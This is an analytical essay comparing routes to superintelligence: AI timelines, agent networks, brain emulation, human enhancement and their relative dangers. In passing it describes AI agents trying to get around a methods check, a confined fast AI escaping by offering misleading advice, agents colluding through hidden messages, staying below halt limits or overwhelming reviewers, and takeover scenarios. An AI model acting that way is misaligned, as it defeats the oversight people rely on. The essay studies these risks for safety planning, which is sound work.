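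The group was far from superintelligent. It worked on one kind of problem, duplicated effort and sometimes broke down into conflict. Its members also spent days trying to get around a check on their methods, which they wrongly assumed was part of the test. More than a thousand agents in contact with each other failed to correct this mistake, as one might expect if they reasoned alike.

MoltBook's two million agents, which had no common task, mostly ignored each other. A far smaller group with the same problem to solve organised itself within hours. Two cases with different models can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a shared problem matters more than the number of agents.

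### How anyone would notice

Developers test models before release, but no one is responsible for testing a network that has no owner. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a group that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. An investigator would need to give the strongest member the same tools and total computing budget as the group, because otherwise the group might succeed only by doing more work. The teams in the financial benchmark don't meet this standard. They made a hard task easier, but single agents could already do it about a third of the time.

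This sign appears only after the network has acquired the ability, so Tomašev and colleagues also recommend tracking how fast new collaborations produce new abilities. The change might be gradual, or it might come suddenly when somebody introduces a better system for distributing tasks. Tests of individual agents would miss a sudden change of this kind, because each agent would perform exactly as it had before.

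Another sign is a stable sub-network whose members exchange a lot of information. An observer can measure its density by dividing the number of pairs in contact by the number of possible pairs. Twenty agents have 190 possible pairs, so a sub-network of that size with 150 active links has a density of 79 per cent. In a network of 1,200 agents, which has 719,400 possible pairs, it would stand out even if the whole network was sparse. But dense traffic isn't proof of intelligence, as the Minecraft teams showed, so investigators can use it only to decide where to look.

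Stability is harder to measure because agents come and go. Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, notes that coordinators disappeared during the July incident but their projects, records and conventions passed to others. A monitor that tracked only individual agents would have recorded constant turnover and missed the continuity of the projects, which lasted at least until many of the runs ended. Grinbaum describes the result as more than a collection of individuals but less than a full corporate agent, partly because it had no settled membership or decision-making procedure.

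Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, offer a more exact test for whether a group is one agent. A group passes if treating it as a single rational decision-maker with a goal correctly predicts what it does. The prediction must also hold when circumstances change. In outline, an investigator would:

1. model each member separately, including its options and what it tries to achieve;
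2. build a simpler model in which one imaginary agent makes all the group's choices in pursuit of one goal;
3. change something, such as which outcomes earn a reward, and check whether the two models still agree.

Their example is an actor-critic system, a common kind of learning program with two parts. The critic tries to predict the reward for each action, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Neither part aims at the reward itself. Suppose two actions earn 3 and 5 points. Once the critic has learned these values, the actor chooses the second action. If the rewards are swapped, the critic learns the new values and the actor switches to the first. The pair behaves just like one agent trying to maximise the reward, so the simpler model, which treats it as a single agent, is a good one.

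Anything can be described as pursuing a goal that every outcome satisfies equally, so Jørgensen and colleagues distinguish trivial agents from those whose behaviour responds to circumstances. They also use their method to measure how far different voting systems turn a set of voters into one agent. Voting doesn't always do this. If three agents rank three plans as ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so no single ranking fits all three majority preferences.

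The test would be difficult to apply to a real network, since an investigator would need a model of every important member and permission to experiment on many firms' systems. It also measures unity rather than intelligence, so a simple two-part program can pass, while a market of agents could outperform every human research field without having any goal of its own. Such a market would still be superintelligent, because the contest with tens of thousands of experts depends only on results. The causal test would show whether people could predict the network's behaviour by attributing goals to it, which also matters for questions about collusion.

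### Whether such a network would be a purpose-built AI

An unplanned network that won that contest would be an alternative to purpose-built AI, even though developers had built all its members, provided that no single member could have won alone. If one could, the superintelligence would be that purpose-built member rather than the network.

The classification changes if one developer designs the whole system. A company that ran a million copies of its model under one coordinator and sold access to the result would have built a single product. Teams in the experiments did best when someone had matched their organisation to the task, while the unplanned groups observed so far have been either ineffective or narrow. A superintelligence made of many agents is therefore more likely to be a developer's product than to arise by accident, though in the July incident agents organised themselves further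 than their developer intended.

People might also fill some of the roles. Tomašev and colleagues still count a network as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it sets its own objectives, coordinates the work, and hires people only for narrow expert tasks or physical work. A network that paid a technician to run an experiment would qualify, but a human research director who used the same agents would not be part of a patchwork AGI, even if the agents did equally good work.

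That distinction concerns who is in charge, not where the ability comes from. The source of the ability can be found with the test for human-machine teams, which is to remove the people and see what the network loses. If it loses only manual labour, the intelligence is artificial, but if it can no longer choose promising research directions, the superintelligence is a very large human-machine team.

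## Comparing how soon each route could arrive

One way to compare the routes is by how long a round of improvement takes, from making one change to using its results to make the next. Human-machine teams and networks of AI agents improve whenever a developer releases a better model, so they advance about as fast as purpose-built AI. Institutions, implants and enhanced people improve much more slowly.

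### Months, years and generations

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. Between the end of March 2025 and early March 2026, the top score rose eight times, or about every six weeks. Some of these gains came from giving existing models more time to compute their answers, so three or four months is a fairer estimate for one developer's round of improvement.

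A company that reorganises its research may wait years to learn whether the new structure works. Developing brain implants is about as slow. Neuralink's first recipient got an implant in 2024, and the company received permission for a late-stage trial in late 2026.

Enhancing people before birth takes longest. A child conceived in 2027 would finish school around 2046 and a first degree around 2050, and only then start research. If that person immediately found a better way to enhance children, the children who benefited would start research around 2075.

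Suppose that each round raised research output by 10 per cent, whichever route it belonged to. Output would then double after about 7.3 rounds.

| Route | One round | Time to double | Rounds in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models, and the teams and networks that use them | 3 months | 22 months | 100 |
| Institutions and implants | 3 years | 22 years | 8 |
| Generations of people | 25 years | 180 years | 1 |

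A single human generation would have to increase output about 14,000-fold to match a hundred rounds of AI improvement. Repeated embryo selection in a laboratory might take only six months a round, but the same scientists would have to run every round, and they would have no cleverer colleagues until the resulting children grew up.

A human brain emulation is unlikely before the mid-2040s, but once one exists, it could improve quickly because its owners could copy and edit it like other software.

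### How fast effective computing power grows

Effective computing power counts better algorithms as extra hardware, so halving the calculations a program needs for the same result counts the same as doubling the number of chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold each year. They round this down from 11.25, the product of the yearly growth factors for computing per dollar (1.5), spending on hardware (2.5) and algorithmic efficiency (3).

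They call this conservative, partly because algorithmic efficiency grows six times a year by another estimate. But the true figure could also be lower. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times a year. The experiment covered only small models and only the first stage of training, so it may miss much of what leading laboratories achieved.

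Spending can't keep growing 2.5 times a year. After a decade it would be about 9,500 times higher, rising from $100 billion a year to more than $900 trillion, several times what the world economy produces. Even if spending stays flat, Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of a fixed AI task to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, when a child conceived in 2027 would still be at primary school.

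More computing doesn't guarantee proportionally more ability. If each equal step in ability needed ten times as much effective computing as the one before, tenfold annual growth in effective computing would produce steady progress of one step a year, not an explosion.

### Advantages that grow with computing power

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that increase as computers improve:

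- They can take in and produce information very quickly. A language model can already read several books in seconds.
- They can think faster, or follow many lines of thought at once.
- They can hold far more in working memory, and memorise large parts of the internet.
- They can move to a better computer, possibly while running.
- Their owners can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned, and can pause or restore the copies.
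- Copies can share what they learn directly, without putting it into words.

A company gets faster computers too, but its staff still read and talk at human speed. An emulation would benefit from copying and faster hardware, but a faithful one would keep a human's small working memory, and its copies would have to teach each other much as people do.

Digital minds also have disadvantages. Analog systems such as brains could in principle use less energy. Genewein and colleagues also cite an argument that people form deep, general concepts because they can communicate so little information, and that machines might never need to form such concepts. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up many human concepts, though it isn't clear whether they could form equally good new ones.

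### Why feedback is stronger for software

People and machines can improve their thinking by changing its basic design, storing more knowledge or dividing up work. Companies and states can store knowledge and divide work, but they can't redesign their members' brains. Genetic enhancement can change the brain's design, but only once a generation. AI developers can make all three kinds of improvement to their systems within months.

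In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) expects AI to improve much faster than civilisation has, because an AI could reinvest its gains in its own hardware and algorithms. People gained enormously from agriculture, science and computers, but could never use those gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. This is a good reason not to treat past economic growth as a limit on how fast AI could improve, but it doesn't show that the returns from reinvestment would be large.

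He illustrates the returns with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to k further neutrons, and the reaction could sustain itself only if k was at least 1. At k = 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes because a few of the neutrons appeared late. If they had all appeared at once, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Delays matter in the same way for the routes to superintelligence, since better software can take effect in weeks, while better chips may need a new factory and enhanced people must first grow up.

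For AI, k is the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. One of Benthall's critics thought k was well below 1 for companies. Yudkowsky presents the argument that it would be below 1 for AI too, because most search problems need exponentially more computing for each equal gain. Growth is steady if k is slightly above 1, as in the world economy, and explosive if k is far above 1.

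Where the feedback happens also matters. In a local explosion, one system improves itself so quickly that no one else can keep up. In a distributed one, many AIs and companies improve each other, and no single system contributes more than a small share. Yudkowsky attributes roughly the distributed view to the economist Robin Hanson. A local explosion would favour a purpose-built AI as the first superintelligence, while a distributed one would give a network a better chance.

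Judging by public evidence, AI progress so far appears to be spread across several companies. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led its index for about a year from March 2023, but no later model has led for much more than three months. If one company's feedback had become much stronger than its rivals', its lead should have grown. However, a company could have such a lead in models it hasn't released.

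### What could slow AI down

Genewein and colleagues describe several bottlenecks and leave open how serious each will be. High-quality human text may run out this decade, although AI can generate some of its own training data. Research may get harder as the easy discoveries are made. Even a very fast digital researcher has to wait for experiments to finish, and chip factories take a long time to build.

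Evaluation may be the hardest of these problems. Developers need to know whether a change has made a model better, but nobody has a reliable way to score general ability above the human level. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities that matter for AI research are already becoming harder to measure.

The work people still do also limits the speed-up, as in any human-machine team. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that once AI was writing most of the company's code, human review became a bottleneck.

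These arguments make an intelligence explosion less certain, but they would have to be very strong to change the order in which the routes arrive. If AI needed five more years at its present pace to become superintelligent, progress would have to slow to about a fifth of that pace for the first children selected in 2027 to start research before AI reached superintelligence.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

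AI has produced major results in mathematics this year. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level problems. No AI yet outperforms a whole research field at virtually everything, and models still seem poor at judging which research ideas are worth pursuing.

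The pace is harder to establish than the achievements. A language model first learns to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it does so. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on the same sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

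The graph alone is weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, because there is a simpler explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. That explanation fits the timing and doesn't require AI to have sped up the research.

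Loss also leaves out a large part of progress. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as solving science problems. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had similar losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly. More recently the mismatch has reversed. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers see no break in two broader measures of capability to match the one in loss.

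### How much of AI research AI does

Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. On a standard test of speeding up training code, its best model made the code run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

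People still make most of the decisions about the direction of AI research. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and had its models suggest the next step. The best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. AI can therefore help researchers recover from mistakes, but these results are far from showing that it could direct the research.

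METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. The estimated overall speed-up falls from 2 to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

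A sceptical blogger offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI coding agents. Anthropic's later doubling might be the same change arriving about a year late. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support, since it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. But METR had internal data that the blogger lacked, so its conclusion deserves more weight, though not complete confidence.

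Forecasts of when AI will do nearly all AI research differ by years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that puts near-full automation at the end of 2027. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa describes a simple model that predicted 99 per cent automation in about 2032. Even if automation arrived ten years later than Kwa's model predicted, it would come before the first children selected in 2027 could contribute.

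### How Vinge's forecast has held up

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. His forecast looks much better than that of Good, who thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built by the end of the twentieth century.

Vinge's claim that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building pure AI looks wrong. As of late 2026, embryo selection offers a gain of a few IQ points, and the people born from it will start work around 2050. Brain implants communicate more slowly than speech. Meanwhile, AI has gone from a research topic to a technology that can prove theorems.

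A defender of Vinge could answer that AI research now depends on amplification, because engineers use AI to build better AI, and he counted human-machine teams as amplification. Developers also built on human minds, as he recommended, by training models on human writing. But the resulting ability is in the machine, and it grows whether or not the users become cleverer.

### How the routes affect one another

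Enhanced people would probably speed up AI development, as Bostrom expected, but only if no one had built superintelligent AI before they could start contributing in 2050. Reforming institutions could help sooner. A laboratory that chose its experiments more wisely would benefit within a few years, and the same reforms might also help it notice dangers.

AI does more to speed up the other routes than they do to speed up AI. It has already cut the cost of tracing neurons, and more advanced systems could design the experiments that emulation needs or find the genetic variants that affect intelligence. This would help emulation more than embryo selection, because emulation mainly needs data and cheaper methods, while embryo selection would still have to wait for children to grow up. As Anthropic notes, even a more intelligent system can't learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting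 those decades.

If superintelligent AI comes first, it may then produce superintelligent emulations and enhanced people. These would be ways for people to catch up with AI rather than alternatives to it.

### What a long halt would change

Suppose that in 2027 every country stopped training AI models more capable than today's, but allowed all other research to continue. If laboratories could reliably make human eggs and sperm from stem cells by 2035, which is optimistic, thirteen rounds of embryo selection would take until about 2041. The first greatly enhanced children would be born in 2042 and start research around 2064.

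| Halt ends | People | Emulation | Likely first superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2037, after 10 years | The children selected in 2027 are about nine | Very unlikely for humans | AI, soon after the halt |
| 2052, after 25 years | Modestly selected people have just started research, and greatly enhanced children are about ten | Possible | AI or emulations |
| 2077, after 50 years | Greatly enhanced people have been doing research for over a decade | Plausible | Emulations or a large group of enhanced people |

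The rival routes would have to succeed during the halt, because AI would probably return quickly afterwards. If computing power per dollar kept growing 1.5-fold a year, a dollar would buy about 58 times as much after 10 years and 25,000 times as much after 25. That growth might well slow, especially if the halt reduced demand for chips, but even a fraction of it would give AI a large head start.

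A halt on new models would also leave the existing ones in use. With computing 58 times cheaper, a company could run 58 times as many agents for the same money and spend ten years learning to organise them. Human-machine teams would have longer to improve, since the AI would no longer be overtaking its human partners. Both routes would have a better chance than embryo selection of producing superintelligence in the first ten years, though current models may be too weak or too similar to each other for either to succeed.

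The 50-year case depends heavily on what the halt forbids. If it also restricted very large computing projects, it would hold back emulation, and enhanced people would become the most likely first superintelligence. If it restricted embryo selection but not emulation, emulation would be more likely than enhanced people to come first.

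## Comparing the dangers of each route

A slow route gives people more time to prepare, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a safer superintelligence. How dangerous a superintelligence would be depends mostly on where its values come from, how fast it acts, whether rivals can keep it in check, whether anyone would notice it, and whether people can stop it.

### Five questions for every route

Purpose-built AI does poorly on most of these. Its values come from training, and developers cannot reliably confirm which values it has learned. It works at machine speed, and if it improved itself quickly enough, one developer's system could get far ahead of every rival. But the developer can test it before release and switch it off, at least until it can run on computers the developer doesn't control.

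Speed also makes a system harder to stop. Vinge argued that confining a fast mind wouldn't work for long. He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned by masters who think a million times more slowly. A prisoner could plan for ten years while the masters did about five minutes of thinking, and could eventually offer "helpful advice" that also let the prisoner escape. He expected built-in rules to fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable, and competition would then favour the dangerous versions.

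The prison argument depends heavily on how much faster the prisoner thinks than the guards. Present hardware might run an emulated brain at about five times human speed, so the guards would have two years to think while the prisoner did the same ten years of planning. The argument also assumes that the prisoner wants to get out, so a system's values may matter even more than its speed.

| Route | Source of values | Speed | Can rivals check it? | Would anyone notice? | Can people stop it? |
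|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built AI | Training | Machine speed | Perhaps not, if one developer pulls ahead | The developer probably would, outsiders might not | Yes, until it can run elsewhere |
| Enhanced people | Human nature and upbringing | Human speed | Yes, especially each other | Yes, over decades | People can end the programme, but its members have rights |
| Human-machine teams | The people, and the AI's training | Between the two | Yes, if rivals have similar AI | Usually | Yes, while the people understand the work |
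| Emulated brains | One person's mind, plus any edits | About five times human speed now, perhaps far more later | Depends on who owns the computers | Probably, because the project is so large | The owner can pause them |
| Networks of AI agents | Many developers and customers | Machine speed | Members might, unless they collude | Perhaps not | With difficulty, because nobody owns the whole |
| Institutions | Laws, incentives and members | Human speed, rising as they adopt AI | Yes, by others of equal size | Yes, but slow changes attract little alarm | Courts can dissolve a company, but not a powerful state |

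A system with an owner can be dangerous even if its own values are harmless. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence confers, not the chance that it goes rogue. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise lists a takeover by whoever controls a superintelligence as a separate risk from a takeover by AI. An obedient superintelligence would pass every test of its own values and still make its owner a dictator if the owner wanted that. So a human-machine team isn't automatically safer than an AI working alone, because the people in it may restrain the machine but may also use it to seize power.

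### Human values and human ambition

*Biological superintelligence*, an online forum post, argues for minds modelled on the human brain, including enhanced people and emulations. It claims that such minds would avoid the alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI goals that people would endorse. Enhanced children would grow up in families, depend on other people for food and company, and learn ordinary morality, so nobody would have to write down what fairness means.

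Vinge had hoped to reach a similar conclusion in 1993 but couldn't. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals' intelligence would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have led people to treat competition as deadly, even though losers today can copy the winners' methods or join their businesses. He thought that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one descended from animals that fought with teeth and claws.

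He was right that human ancestry does not guarantee kindness, but his comparison shows only that a designed mind could be better, not that it is likely to be. We know roughly what people are like. Very few would want to kill everyone, though more would take absolute power if they could. We have no comparable experience with designed minds, whose goals could be much better or much worse than any human's.

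Enhanced people would also have equals who could oppose them. If one in a thousand members of a cohort of 100,000 wanted to rule the world, there would be 100 potential dictators and 99,900 people of similar ability who could stop them. This protection would be weaker if one government ran the programme, chose the parents and educated the children, because the members might then be genetically similar and share the government's aims. People outside the cohort would also be less protected, since they would depend on the enhanced people disagreeing with each other.

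Human enhancement has the advantage of being slow. Schools, employers and governments would have decades to observe the first enhanced generation before a later one became much more capable. By then, however, stopping would be harder, because a country can close a laboratory but can't switch off its citizens, and the most capable of them would have a say in the decision.

### Copied and edited minds

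*Superintelligence 27*, a post from the reading group on Bostrom's book, gives three reasons to think emulations would be safer than designed AI, along with Bostrom's doubts about each. People already understand how human minds behave, but they would understand modified minds less well. An emulation would inherit human values, but copying someone's values faithfully might take a more accurate scan than copying their ability to do a job. Emulations might also improve more slowly than AI, but it isn't clear why they would, and a slower transition would leave more time for several competing powers to develop.

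Eth is more optimistic in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argues that brains tolerate small errors, that psychologists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies, and that society would probably choose unusually ethical people to scan first. He also points out that none of the seven billion beings who already had human-level intelligence had taken over the world.

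Copying weakens that last argument. Dictators need soldiers, police and officials, and many have fallen when those people stopped obeying. Someone with 20,000 copies of their own mind could fill these jobs with copies who shared their aims. The copies might quarrel later, as their experiences diverged, but at the start they would be far more loyal than any human staff. Anyone whose mind was to be copied would therefore need strict screening, since one mistake could be multiplied thousands of times.

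Editing also weakens the argument from inherited values. An owner could make hundreds of small changes to an emulation, test each version and keep whichever worked hardest or complained least. If each edit had a 1 per cent chance of seriously changing the emulation's values, a hundred edits would have a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once. Eth notes that emulations would have reasons to resist such changes, because few people want to become someone they would dislike. But the owner controls the computer and can pause or delete an emulation, which gives it good reason to fear its owner, and that fear is another source of conflict.

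Competition could have the same effect even if no owner meant harm. Eth discusses *The Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy where emulations do almost all the work. Employers copy the most profitable workers, so profitability would matter much more than the ethical standards that governed the first scans. Hanson expects these workers to be patient, law-abiding and good at preparing for disasters, but he also expects much fiercer competition than today's, which could lead firms to treat safeguards as optional.

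Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If computing power per dollar kept growing 1.5-fold a year, the same money would buy about 3,300 times as much computing power in 20 years. If the breakthrough came then, many thousands of emulations might follow the first within weeks. Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the first emulations would then be more numerous.

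Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the safety of brain emulation depends heavily on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights over processor time, but is more likely to destabilise international politics if thieves can easily steal that time. An emulation able to steal computers could copy itself without permission. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research, but warn that it may add to the danger if the computers that run emulations can't be kept secure. AI developers face a similar problem with copies of their models, but stealing an emulation would also mean kidnapping a person.

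### Whether two transitions are safer than one

Bostrom had a more general doubt about emulation. Because AI can eventually become more powerful than any emulated brain, a world that develops emulations first would still have to get through the arrival of superintelligent AI. Going straight to AI avoids facing the risks of emulation first, and if all goes well, the AI can help people handle emulation safely later.

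Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 30 per cent risk of permanent catastrophe. Suppose also that developing emulations first carries a 15 per cent risk, and that AI then carries a 10 per cent risk because emulations help to manage it. The chance of surviving both stages is 0.85 × 0.90, or 76.5 per cent, so the total risk is 23.5 per cent and developing emulations first is safer. If the later AI risk is 20 per cent instead, the chance of survival is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68 per cent, so the total risk is 32 per cent. Going straight to AI is then safer, even though emulations have cut the AI risk by a third.

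If d is the direct risk, e the emulation risk and a the later AI risk, the two paths are equally dangerous when (1 − e)(1 − a) = 1 − d, which gives a = (d − e)/(1 − e). With d at 30 per cent and e at 15 per cent, a is 0.15/0.85, or about 17.6 per cent. Emulations would therefore have to remove at least two-fifths of the AI risk to make up for the risk they add.

| Risk of the emulation transition | Later AI risk at which both paths are equal |
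|---|---|
| 5% | 26.3% |
| 15% | 17.6% |
| 25% | 6.7% |
| 30% or more | Emulation first is never safer |

The formula also applies to enhanced people. If their arrival carried a 5 per cent risk, they would need to reduce the AI risk only from 30 to about 26 per cent to offset that.

The later AI transition may be safer for several reasons. Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them than over ordinary people. Whoever led in emulation might also have a long enough lead to develop AI without racing anyone. Eth adds that emulations could help teach an AI human values, because some proposals rely on people's feedback, and an emulated reviewer running a thousand times faster than a person could give a thousand years of feedback in one year. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman,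 Salamon also treats emulation as a possible help in building safe AI, not as a stable end point.

Bostrom thought that developing emulations first would probably make the later AI transition safer, but that it was very unclear whether this would lower the total risk. A single estimate of the risk from the later AI transition understates the uncertainty. If one careful group controlled all the emulations, it might reduce that risk to 5 per cent, while rival firms racing with emulated staff might leave it at 30 per cent. If these outcomes were equally likely, the average would be 17.5 per cent, almost exactly the break-even point for total risk.

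The calculation also leaves out the possibility that research on brains could produce brain-inspired AI before emulation. Bostrom considered this the most dangerous kind of AI, because it would be too messy to align easily and would lack the compassion of a real person. Suppose it carried a 45 per cent risk, and attempting emulation otherwise carried a risk of 23.5 per cent. Attempting emulation would then be worse than going straight to AI if it had more than about a 30 per cent chance of producing brain-inspired AI first.

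Waiting for emulation adds risk too. If wars, pandemics and other causes carried a 0.2 per cent risk of permanent catastrophe each year, a 20-year wait would carry a risk of about 4 per cent and raise the favourable total from 23.5 to 26.5 per cent. The sum also gives every catastrophe equal weight, although a lasting human dictatorship and human extinction are very different outcomes. The comparison also depends on people being able to choose which technology arrives first, which looks doubtful when AI is decades ahead of emulation.

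### How well-behaved agents can do harm together

With a network of AI agents, the dangers can come from the connections between the members. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the possible failures into three kinds:

- Miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to act together.
- Conflict, in which agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any.
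- Collusion, in which agents cooperate when people want them to compete.

One of their experiments shows how miscoordination can arise. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, which they took to require moving left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in only two. The training made this result almost guaranteed, but developers in different countries could train models to follow conflicting conventions by accident.

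Conflict can occur even if every agent faithfully serves its own client. Suppose ten agents fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next year, up to that limit. They can each take 5 tonnes a year indefinitely. If each takes 6 instead, 80 tonnes are left at the start of the second year and 40 at the start of the third, which is less than the 60 they plan to catch. Each client gains two extra tonnes over the first two years, but if the agents catch the remaining 40 tonnes in the third, there will be no fish left for any client.

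The GovSim benchmark tests language models on shared-resource problems involving fishing, grazing land and pollution. Hammond and colleagues report that even the most advanced of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. In another study they describe, models ran eight simulated countries, and all five models tested escalated somewhat towards conflict although they had peaceful options. These models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

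However, better models won't necessarily solve all three problems. Miscoordination comes partly from a lack of skill, so it should become rarer as agents get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion come from incentives, and more capable agents may be better at exploiting those incentives. Pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high from market responses alone, without exchanging messages. Similarly, the agents in the July 2026 incident cooperated when their developer needed them to work separately, although they weren't meant to compete.

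Even when a network of AI agents has obviously caused harm, it may be hard to say who is responsible. If one firm's agent gathers market news, a second firm's summarises it, and a third firm's trades on the summary, a small error at the first step can lead to a large loss at the last. The firms might each show that their agent met the usual standards, and none designed the chain. Lawyers call this the problem of many hands. Corporate law handles a version of it by making the company liable as a single legal person, but an unplanned network has no owner to sue and no assets of its own.

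### Governing a network like a market

Tomašev and colleagues propose making such networks safer by regulating them much as governments regulate financial markets. Their scheme has four layers of defence: the rules of the market, minimum standards for each agent, live monitoring, and outside regulation.

Agents would trade inside a sandbox, a controlled environment with a limited number of monitored connections to the outside world. Each would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner, who would answer for the actions of that agent and any agents it creates. Tamper-proof records would let investigators trace a harmful result to the decision that caused it. Before an agent took on a risky task, its owner would put down a deposit and would lose it if the agent behaved badly. Circuit breakers would slow or halt trading when activity rose suspiciously fast, as they do on stock exchanges.

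They would also charge agents for harming others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with repetitive text makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate. An automatic fee could be high for text that is 95 per cent redundant and low for new, reliable information.

They argue that all this could make a network easier to govern than a single superintelligence, because regulators can watch transactions but can't easily read a mind. The July incident gives this some support. Investigators reconstructed much of it from the agents' messages, which they couldn't have done if one model had made the same plans silently. But the advantage lasts only as long as the messages mean what they seem to mean, and Hammond and colleagues list hidden messages among the ways agents could collude.

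Four layers offer much better protection than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each layer independently missed a fifth of dangerous events, all four would miss only one event in 625. If the same weakness defeated every layer, they could still miss one in five. Tomašev and colleagues recognise the condition, and several of the weak points they admit could affect more than one layer:

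- The sandbox has to leak. Agents are useful because they affect the outside world, and every connection that lets them do so is a possible way out.
- Human reviewers can't keep up. If agents made ten million transactions a day and one in a thousand needed ten minutes of a person's attention, the reviews would take about 200 people working full-time. Agents that wanted to get something past them could send more requests.
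- Safer agents may lose business. Checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so customers may prefer one without them. Safety certificates could let careful developers charge more, but only if somebody can measure the risks of complex tasks reliably.
- Agents can learn to stay just below any fixed limit that would trigger a halt. Keeping the limits secret and changing them would help, although agents could still discover them by trial and error.
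- Whoever captured the central registry and monitoring system could switch off the protections or turn them against others. This could be a company, a government or the network itself.

Stopping a network is also harder than stopping a program. An agent may have handed parts of its task to dozens of others, so switching it off leaves their work running unless someone has tracked every handover. Above all, the scheme depends on agents joining the sandbox, and those that cause an accidental superintelligence might be trading outside it.

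### What corporate misconduct shows about AI

Critics such as Ted Chiang compare AI with corporations that pursue profit at everyone else's expense. Arbital replies that corporate misconduct is weak evidence about AI, because companies consist of people. Directors and employees would refuse to carry out a plan that killed them and their families, however profitable it was. They also personally risk prison for crimes that would mostly benefit shareholders, such as having a rival's chief executive murdered. Every company also faces other companies, governments and a public who think as fast as it does.

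A superintelligent AI might have none of these restraints. It could act faster than people could respond, run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, and get so far ahead that it no longer needed to trade or bargain with anyone.

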